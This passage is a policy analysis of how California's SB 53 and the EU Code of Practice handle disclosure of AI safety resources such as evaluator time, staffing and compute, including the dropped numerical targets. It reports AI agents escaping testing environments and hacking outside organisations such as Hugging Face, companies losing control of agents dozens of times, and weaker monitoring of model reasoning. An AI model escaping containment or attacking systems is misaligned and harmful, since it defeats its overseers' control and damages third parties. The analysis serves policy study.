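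The company can also leave room for error in the promise. If it expects to spend 15%, it can promise an annual average of at least 10%, define which projects count as safety, and exclude unusually large training runs or set a separate minimum in chip-hours. If it later lowers the promise, it has to explain why in public, which gives it some reason to keep the promise even when the attorney general takes no action.

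The company gains more credibility if someone is likely to detect a breach. If the chance of detection is one in ten and the likely penalty is $10 million, the expected fine is $1 million, which would hardly deter a company that could save hundreds of millions. Customers and researchers would have to rely mainly on the threat of embarrassment to hold the company to its promise. A promise would be more convincing if an outside auditor checked it each year, but the act only requires companies to describe how they use third parties, not to hire an auditor.

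SB 53 discourages numerical promises more than it encourages them, because a company's lawyers are certain to notice the legal risk, while the gain in credibility is speculative. The incentives are better for reporting past figures. A company that reports last year's safety compute, with a clear definition, cannot later fall short of it. The company only has to report the figure honestly, and the ban on misleading statements gives readers slightly more reason to believe it.

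### The record of enforcement in 2026

The first prominent allegation of a violation came in February, about a month after the act took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

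OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that it had no definitive test of such independence, so it relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

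The dispute shows how much loose wording can protect a company. OpenAI could argue about what its own framework meant, and outsiders had no ruling to settle the question. A promise to devote 15% of compute to safety could also be disputed, mainly over what counts as safety, but once both sides accepted a definition, they could settle the rest from the company's logs.

A much larger test came in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this, since in most cases it requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The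 definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Even a reportable hack would have revealed little about OpenAI's safety resources. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was being used internally. A company does not have to report how many people were monitoring the model or whether they had asked for more help.

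In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor for potentially serious incidents while training or evaluating frontier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Companies would have to spend money and compute on this monitoring, but they would not necessarily have to disclose how much. Darren Kimura, the head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that smaller competitors might find the cost harder to absorb than OpenAI would.

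Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack the same month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, and his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. The state still has to prove these allegations in court.

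They closely resemble the conduct that SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. SB 53 could still matter, since a business practice can violate the unfair competition law by breaking another statute. The choice also suggests that companies should not judge their legal risk by SB 53's $1 million limit alone, because a misleading claim about safety resources could expose them to liability under older and broader laws.

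The case also suggests how hard it would be to obtain resource figures. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. If this is accurate, an official with legal powers struggled to get a full list of incidents, which is more basic information than who was monitoring the agents and for how many hours. However, the state's complaint did make the figure of 80 public, and a lawsuit could bring out staffing records in the same way.

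Days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies under the unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also begins with the Hugging Face attack. In it, the nonprofits ask the court for an order governing the companies' conduct. They could not have sought SB 53 penalties, because only the attorney general can.

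None of these accounts reports a penalty under SB 53. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a new bill, backed by Bonta, that would slow AI development and manage its risks better.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could suspend or replace California's rules by legislating. Federal legislation could also affect New York and Illinois, which have enacted related laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

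In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That ban would probably cover SB 53. The draft would still require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

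A Senate draft followed in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a court might ask after an accident whether a reasonable company would have assigned more testers or allowed more time, and the company would then have to produce its records.

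Both proposals were still drafts when these reports appeared, and Carnegie's November report described the federal government as still working through many of the same questions as California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. An agency with that power could require a standard measure of safety staff or testing time without waiting for new legislation. If Congress instead suspended the state laws without creating an equivalent duty for companies to follow their own frameworks, a developer that had promised 15% of its compute to safety would no longer face SB 53's penalty for delivering 8%.

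## The EU Code of Practice: resource information for the regulator

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice promise to tell a regulator what resources they gave the teams that tested their most advanced models. California's SB 53 does not require this. The regulator receives the information in confidence, and companies can leave it out of the summaries they publish. The Code also makes a company's leaders responsible for overseeing the staff, money and compute used to manage severe risks, but the company has to report those amounts only if the regulator asks.

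### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The underlying duties come from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. The two main duties, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), are to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. Article 55 also covers serious incidents and cybersecurity, but it does not mention staff, budgets or testing time.

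The Code fills in some of that detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its provisions on safety resources are in the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The other two chapters cover copyright and basic documentation.

Companies subject to Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code, and may receive more requests for information. The Code's resource provisions can therefore affect non-signatories too. For example, a non-signatory that gave its evaluators much less time than the Code suggests might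 have to explain the difference.

Following the Code does not guarantee that a company has complied with the law. Companies may use the fact that they follow it as evidence, but only official EU technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Signatories may also withdraw at any time, so a company that found the resource provisions too expensive could leave and try to satisfy Article 55 some other way.

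*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page that the European Commission keeps up to date, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter has a narrower reach than the total suggests, because it matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and the others may leave it out when they sign.

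METR found no published safety framework from Mistral under the Seoul commitments. Mistral has signed the Code, however, so it must give the AI Office a framework if it offers a model with systemic risk, even if the public sees only a summary.

### What company leaders must oversee

Measure 8.2 is the broadest of the resource provisions. Under Measure 8.1, a company decides who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks that it is adequate. Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies (its board and top executives) to oversee the allocation of resources to those people. The resources must include staff, money, compute, and access to information and knowledge.

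Measure 8.2 is more precise than the Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" and sets a better standard. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating those risks. A company therefore cannot reduce the resources it needs by promising to do less, as it can under the Seoul text, because its models would be just as dangerous.

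However, the company assesses the danger itself. Suppose its two biologists find little sign that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two biologists then look like an appropriate number. But if they found little because they had no time for the harder tests, the low risk estimate used to justify the staffing is a result of having too few staff. An outsider would need to see both the risk assessment and the staffing behind it to notice the problem.

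The measure also doesn't specify what overseeing an allocation involves. A conscientious board might receive a yearly paper listing each safety team's full-time equivalents, budget and compute, and ask why one team had shrunk. A regulator could then request a full set of resource figures from the board papers. Another board might only hear from an executive that the teams have what they need, and that company may never have compiled the figures.

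Official guidance gives companies more help in assigning responsibility for risks than in working out what resources, such as staff, the work needs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets both measures and suggests priorities for each. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which covers responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It provides a detailed checklist only for that measure.

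Under Commitment 9, signatories promise to provide resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents, in proportion to the incident's severity and their model's part in it. The incident report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the causes, including any safeguards that failed. It does not have to state how many people were monitoring the model, although the causes could include the fact that nobody was.

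### What evaluation teams must receive

Appendix 3.4 is more concrete because it covers one task, testing a model before release. The company must give its evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and relevant information such as earlier test results. It must also give them enough time, compute, staff and engineering support. Team members should have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a doctorate or three years of relevant work.

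Each resource prevents a particular kind of mistake. Evaluators need compute to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one out of twenty attempts, a team that has enough compute for only two attempts will probably miss it. Evaluators also need engineers, because a software bug or a model's refusal to answer can make the model look less capable than it is.

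Refusals caused this difficulty in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that the company counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice reduces the risk of missing an ability, but it may also credit the model with abilities it lacks. More engineering time could show which of the refused tasks the model can do.

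Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days or more as an example of a suitable testing time for most risks and testing methods. This is not a minimum, and the appropriate period depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. An earlier draft contained numerical targets for resources, but this is the only amount the final text gives for any resource.

The 20 days cover designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results, so not all of them need to be spent working with the new model. A team could reach the 20-day example by spending eight days adapting its tests on an older model and then 12 days with the new one. A company could also argue that an established test needs only 12 days in total, but 12 days would be harder to defend for a new test of whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it.

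A period of 20 business days also does not measure how much work anyone does. Three full-time evaluators would provide 60 person-days in that time, while one consultant working on the model one day a week would provide four. The separate requirement for adequate staffing should rule out the second arrangement, but it includes no example number to help a regulator decide what counts as adequate.

Appendix 3.5 extends these requirements to independent external evaluators. A company must involve them unless its model is as safe as or safer than an earlier one that meets the Code's criteria, or unless it looks early and fails to find anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

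The company may choose its evaluators. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. That decision alone would not breach the appendix if other qualified evaluators had tested the model. The company may also accept an outside team's assurance that it has enough staff, so it might not know how many people did the evaluation.

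The AI Office is developing scores for these evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would cover an evaluator's qualifications and its independence from the company. Even an evaluator with an excellent score might not be able to assess a model adequately in only three days.

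### What the company tells the AI Office

Measure 7.3 requires a company to describe in its Model Report "the access and other resources provided" to its internal evaluation teams and to external evaluators. Time should count as one of these resources, because Appendix 3.5 lists "access, information, time, and other resources" together. The report must also include the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can consider the resources alongside the work they supported.

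The Code doesn't specify a unit or format for this description. One company might report that four evaluators had the final model for 12 business days, after eight days of preparation. The AI Office could compare that with the 20-day example and ask about the difference. Another might report that its evaluators had adequate time, which only repeats the standard the company is supposed to meet. Martino Lena argues that companies can fulfil the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because they decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

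Companies already have similar freedom in how they evaluate biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that these evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Descriptions of resources are likely to be hard to compare too. A regulator reading that one team had "three weeks" and another "15 days" would not know whether the 15 days included weekends.

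External evaluators can send information about their resources directly to the AI Office when the company submits its Model Report. Their account could be more reliable, since they know when their access began and how often it broke down. But the Code treats it as an alternative to the company's description, so the AI Office would normally receive only one version and would have to ask for the other to compare them.

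### From 12 business days to a public summary

Suppose a company gives an outside team 12 business days with a new model and no extra time to prepare. The company has this fact in its records, since it opened and closed the team's access.

The figure should then go into the Model Report, which the AI Office receives under Measure 7.7 without redactions unless national security law requires them. But the company could describe the time as adequate without giving a number, in which case the AI Office would not get the figure unless an official asked for it.

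A company must normally submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the section on evaluators' resources, so officials might not learn about the 12 days until three weeks after customers began using the model.

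Measure 10.1 gives the AI Office another way to get information about resources. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and provide them on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. If an official read that an evaluation team had adequate time, they could ask when the team's access began, when it ended and who decided on the dates.

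The public has no right to the resource information that the regulator can see. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries of its safety framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must at least describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the "safety and security mitigations".

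The glossary makes clear that this last phrase excludes resources. It divides mitigations into safety, security and governance, and puts all of Commitment 8, including the allocation of resources, under governance. The minimum public summary covers only safety and security mitigations. A company could therefore publish the sentence "independent experts tested the model and found the risk acceptable" and leave out the 12 days, without having to claim that the number was secret.

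| Stage | Who sees it | What the Code requires | Would "12 business days" appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records | Company staff | Keep track of evaluations and key decisions | Almost certainly |
| Model Report | AI Office | Describe the resources given to evaluators | Perhaps, since a description need not contain a number |
| Records on request | AI Office | Provide evidence that the company followed the Code | Probably, if an official asks |
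| Public summary | Everyone | Describe risk results and safeguards in general terms, where necessary | Only if the company chooses |

The figure could still reach the public in other ways. Signatories must attach any available reports from external evaluators to the Model Report, and the evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality agreements. An outside team could therefore state in its own report that it had 12 days. The company's internal testers have no equivalent way to publish. The figure might also appear in a California transparency report, though SB 53 does not require it.

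### Safety budgets stay inside the company

The Model Report covers the resources used to test one model, or a few closely related models, and leaves out most safety work. A company might employ 300 full-time equivalents on safety, of whom 20 evaluate a new model while the rest study how models work, review the activity of AI agents or guard model weights. The AI Office should hear about the 20 evaluators. If the company then cut the other 280 to 140, its description of evaluation resources in the next Model Report could stay exactly the same.

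Safety frameworks do not fill this gap. Measure 1.1 requires a framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk "as specified in Commitment 8". This wording concerns responsibility, although one could argue that the framework must also describe resources because Commitment 8 covers them too. When the European Commission explains what frameworks must contain, it refers only to the allocation of responsibilities. A company could name its chief risk officer without stating how many people work for that officer.

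The AI Office can still ask for the wider figures. The Code classes resource allocation as a governance mitigation, so a decision to halve a safety team is plausibly a key decision that companies must track under Measure 10.1. But companies do not have to compile these records in advance, so AI Office staff may not think to ask about a budget cut that does not appear in any document.

### What companies have published

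In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its safety framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said that it designed the document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and that its Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond them.

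Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a public framework to contain resource figures, so companies don't need to add any to comply. A framework also describes how a company tests its models in general, so readers looking for the 12 days would need the summary of a particular Model Report or an equivalent system card.

System cards can be informative without giving resource figures. Martino Lena draws on the GPT-6 Astra card, in which OpenAI disclosed how it treated refusals and reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. Readers learn more about the quality of the evaluation from these details than they would from knowing how many days it took. But the details don't show whether the testers had time to investigate the problems they found.

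The clearest public figures on safety resources came from voluntary announcements, such as Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute and OpenAI's figure of 20% for the added cost of monitoring. The Code does not require companies to publish such figures, so a company could stop releasing them without breaking its commitments.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15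 million, whichever is higher.

With these powers, the AI Office could investigate the 12 business days by asking for access logs and correspondence with the evaluators. It could also test the model itself. If it found a dangerous ability that the evaluators had missed, that would suggest the 12 days were too short. It could also request more testing. The Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, which gives the company a strong reason to report the right number.

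For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code itself, so a company that gave evaluators too little time could argue that it had still met the general duties in Article 55.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which an evaluator might use if they disagreed with a company's account of the testing schedule.

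At least one of the August questions was closely related to safety resources. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. It also asked how they protect models against theft and monitor their use. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and failing to answer the second can lead to a fine.

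The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments during the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

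In October, Virkkunen spoke publicly about information requests that the AI Office had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The subjects closely match those Virkkunen had described in August, so some of these may have been the same requests.

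Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). None of these accounts mentions a fine under the new powers, and the Commission has not published the companies' answers.

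An exemption for research could limit any case. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The people who described the plans to Bloomberg thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code supports this broader view, because its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission may find it hard to compel answers about how many people were watching the agents.

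The AI Office may eventually rely less on written answers. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside a company. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the laboratories. People who worked there every day would soon notice if a testing team had only half the staff it needed.

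### Should the information stay confidential?

Companies can be more candid in a document that only a regulator will read. An evaluation team might write in a Model Report that it ran out of time for a second round of biological tests. If the company had to publish the report, its lawyers would probably want to remove that sentence, and the AI Office would lose the warning. As under the Seoul commitments, there is also a case for withholding from the public any figures on security staffing and compute that could help thieves or competitors.

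Readers could also misunderstand the numbers. Twelve days of testing by an experienced team with well-tried tests may be worth more than 30 days by beginners. If newspapers ranked companies by days of testing, a company could improve its position by counting from an earlier date, without testing more thoroughly.

But because this information is confidential, the public cannot tell what the regulator does with it. If the AI Office accepted 12 days of testing without asking a question, nobody outside would know, even after an accident. Press reports of short testing times at OpenAI suggest that this is a real concern. AI Act officials also have much else to read in a Model Report, and outside researchers who could help them spot an unusually short schedule never see the report.

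Evaluators are also at a disadvantage. If a company offers a team 12 days, the team doesn't know whether another company gave a similar team 25, so it is in a weak position to ask for more. If the company then wrote 20 days in its Model Report, the evaluators might have no opportunity to correct it, although they could contradict a published figure immediately.

The arguments for secrecy are strong for security staffing, detailed compute plans and frank accounts of failed tests, but weak for the number of people who evaluated a model and the number of days they had. Once the model is on the market, those two figures would help a competitor very little and a thief even less. Readers could misunderstand the figures, but a company can reduce that risk by adding a sentence about its evaluators' methods.

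The AI Office could publish some of this information itself, such as the median testing time across all Model Reports. With so few companies involved, it would have to make sure readers could not tell which company had reported what. Martino Lena proposes that the office maintain a public list of the decisions developers face that science alone cannot settle, including when to stop testing. Companies would have to record what they decided in each case and the principles behind it. They could still stop testing after 12 days, but they would have to present that as a choice.

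## Numerical resource targets in the EU Code's second draft

The second draft of the EU Code suggested that large companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. It also measured the engineering effort behind safety tests against each company's largest non-safety project. The independent experts drafting the Code published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third, which omitted the numerical targets, on 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

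Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) arranged the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in three levels. A commitment stated a general duty, a measure explained how to carry it out, and a key performance indicator (KPI) gave a way to track progress. They labelled the indicators "potential", called them preliminary, asked for comments and expected the final Code to contain more detailed ones.

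### The indicators on resources

| Indicator | What it measured | Target |
|---|---|---|
| KPI 10.7.1 | Internal staff hours on exploratory safety research, as a percentage of all research hours | 10% for larger companies; 0% for small and medium-sized companies and those that release only open-source models |
| KPI 10.4.1 | Average engineering hours on model elicitation, in evaluations for the highest risk tiers, compared with the largest internal non-safety project | 75% |
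| KPI 10.4.2 | The same comparison, in evaluations for lower risk tiers | 33% |
| KPI 14.3 | Whether an assessment finds that the company has allocated appropriate responsibility and resources | A positive finding |

Exploratory research looks for dangers that nobody has a test for yet. Routine tests for known dangers, work on safeguards and the protection of model weights would not have counted towards the 10%, so a company that met the target might have spent far more than that on safety overall. The exemption for open-source developers applied regardless of size, so a company with thousands of researchers would have had a target of zero if it released only open-source models.

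Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by fine-tuning it, giving it software tools or switching off its safeguards. If a company's testers spend a week on this and a criminal group later spends six months, the group may find an ability that the testers missed. Measure 10.4 therefore asked companies, when testing for the most severe risks, to roughly match the elicitation effort on their "leading non-safety research projects". The drafters wanted safety tests to get an effort similar to what companies already put into getting the best performance out of models they plan to sell.

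KPI 14.3 contained no number. It depended on regular assessments of whether the company's safety framework was adequate and being followed, including whether its resources were still proportional to the risks of the models planned for the next nine months. Company staff could carry out these assessments, so a company could meet the indicator by concluding that its own resources were adequate. A separate indicator suggested getting a positive assessment from an external auditor, which would have been more convincing.

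### What 10% would have meant

If a company has 500 researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year, they work 900,000 hours in total, so the 10% target comes to 90,000 hours, or 50 full-time people. The company could meet the target by assigning 50 people to the work full-time or by having all 500 spend half a day a week on it. Both arrangements counted equally under the indicator, although a dedicated team would probably get more done.

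Suppose the company starts with only 25 people on exploratory safety research, who work 45,000 hours, or 5% of the total. Another 25 people study why the company's models give inconsistent answers, mainly because customers complain about it. If managers relabel that project as exploratory safety research, the company can report 90,000 hours and reach 10%, though all 50 people are doing the same work as before. The original project proposal, the team's goals for the year and older time records would show what the work was for before the relabeling.

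The company could also keep the 45,000 hours unchanged and shrink the denominator. If it moves 250 of its other researchers into a department called product engineering, its research total falls to 450,000 hours, and the 45,000 hours become 10% of it. Payroll records and organisation charts would show that 250 people had changed department without changing jobs. The company's claims for research tax credits might show this too, if it still described those people as researchers.

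An official who saw only the percentage would miss both tricks. Given the two totals for each year, the official would notice that research hours had halved while the workforce stayed the same size, but the relabelled project would be harder to spot without the project records.

The elicitation targets were difficult even to calculate, because the wording allowed several readings. Suppose a company's largest non-safety project takes 100,000 engineering hours a year, including 20,000 on elicitation, and the company runs ten evaluations for the highest risk tiers. If the 75% applies to the project's elicitation hours, which fits Measure 10.4 best, the ten evaluations together need 15,000 hours of elicitation, a year's work for about eight people. If it applies to all the project's hours, they need 75,000 hours, or about 42 people. If the evaluations must average 75,000 hours each, the total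 is 750,000 hours and more than 400 people, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

On any of these readings, a company could halve its target by splitting its largest project into two equal ones. A shared manager, codebase or budget would suggest that the two were still one project.

### How the targets disappeared

The drafters removed every KPI from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

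On the 10% target, the drafters wrote that they had "removed the percentage-based KPI since it was vulnerable to specification gaming". Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a target while defeating its purpose, as in the relabelled project above. They gave almost the same explanation for dropping indicators under at least five other measures, on subjects as different as evaluation rigour and tool sharing. This suggests that they had lost confidence in numerical indicators generally, rather than in this one specifically. In drafting principles that appear in both versions, they had already warned against unnecessary proxies and rules that companies could circumvent.

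The drafters removed the two elicitation targets for a different reason. They wrote that counting engineering hours "seemed inappropriate for the size and organisational structure" of many developers and "would not be sufficient either". The second objection is more serious, because hours don't measure skill, whatever the company's size.

The drafters gave no separate reason for dropping KPI 14.3, but reported that some stakeholders had found the surrounding commitment too prescriptive, partly because they took the indicators to be compulsory, "which was not our intention in drafting". After developers complained about paperwork, the third draft also removed one of the two assessments that KPI 14.3 relied on, the check on whether a company had followed its framework. The other assessment remained for the time being and still included a question about resources. Torchio and Goodger (2025),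 in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, count adequacy assessments among the most notable removals from the final Code that July.

The third draft was more specific than the second in some ways. It introduced 20 business days as an example of enough testing time, and the final Code keeps that example. It also introduced the list of resources that a company's leaders should oversee, which became part of Measure 8.2. Larger companies had to report the results of their exploratory research, but not the hours they spent on it.

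The drafters also dropped the promise to match non-safety projects, but kept another standard from the second draft, that testers should match the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically manage. This standard is closer to the actual danger but harder to check, because a company can only guess how hard a criminal group would try, whereas it can look up the hours its engineers spent on a project.

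### What companies and others said

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected most directly to the hour targets. It argued that asking developers to commit to "a specific percentage of engineering hours" could lock in current methods of risk assessment and give companies less reason to develop new techniques and automate work such as red teaming.

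This argument has become stronger as companies automate more of their safety work. For example, a count of staff hours would leave out the work done by Anthropic's automated monitors. The paper was less fair in treating the percentages as commitments, since the drafters had called them potential indicators. But Measure 10.4 did contain a promise to roughly match non-safety projects, so companies had some reason to worry.

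Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* argued that the indicators "set perverse incentives and would distract from real model safety", without singling out the ones on resources. Google wanted the Code to set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them. It sent the paper to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to Google Germany's register entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

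Laura Caroli was more sympathetic in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank. She admitted that a commitment to match the effort spent on non-safety projects might sound very prescriptive. But she quoted a blog post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman called discussing safety and capabilities separately a false dichotomy, and concluded that the commitment "should be obvious for responsible companies". Altman's remark also supports the opposite conclusion, since it is hard to divide hours between safety and other work when the two are so closely connected.

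According to Caroli, civil society groups were generally pressing for stricter and more detailed obligations, but neither Caroli's article nor the European Policy Centre brief records any of these groups' views on the hour targets. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft, and their explanations of the changes refer to "stakeholders" and "providers" without naming them.

It is therefore unclear how much lobbying contributed to the removal. Torchio and Goodger believe that industry won significant concessions during the drafting, but they do not mention the removal of the indicators among them. The drafters' technical reasons are strong regardless of lobbying, since an ordinary reorganisation could have doubled a company's score. If the removal was meant to satisfy companies, it didn't succeed. Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of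 EU AI code* that the technology industry still had serious concerns about the third draft.

### Fixed targets or "appropriate" resources?

A fixed measure would make it easier to compare companies. If one company devoted 4% of its research hours to exploratory safety research and another devoted 11%, the AI Office would know which to question first. The company with the lower figure might have a good explanation, but it would have to give it. Under a standard of "appropriate" resources, both companies can answer that their resources suit their risks, and an official who disagrees has to examine each risk assessment before making a case.

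A numerical target would also be easier to enforce. The indicators in the second draft were not compulsory, so a company that reached 7% against a target of 10% would not have broken the Code for that reason alone. But it would have been in a weaker position than a company that fell short of an undefined standard, because nobody could dispute that it had missed the target.

But 10% is six people at a company with 60 researchers and 300 people at one with 3,000. If a thorough search for unknown dangers in a new model takes 20 people, the smaller company could meet the target and still do the job badly. "All research hours" could also include research unrelated to general-purpose AI. Google studies quantum computing, and if those hours counted, its safety share would look smaller than that of an AI company with an identical safety team.

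The comparison with the largest project would have been even less fair. One company might put 200,000 engineering hours into a single project, while another might divide the same hours equally among ten. If all project hours counted, the 75% target would be 150,000 hours for the first company and 15,000 for the second, even if their models were equally dangerous.

A target can also lead companies that exceed it to do less. A company that spends 14% of its research hours on exploratory safety work could cut that to 10% and still report that it met the target, whereas under the "appropriate" standard it would at least have to argue that the reduced hours were enough.

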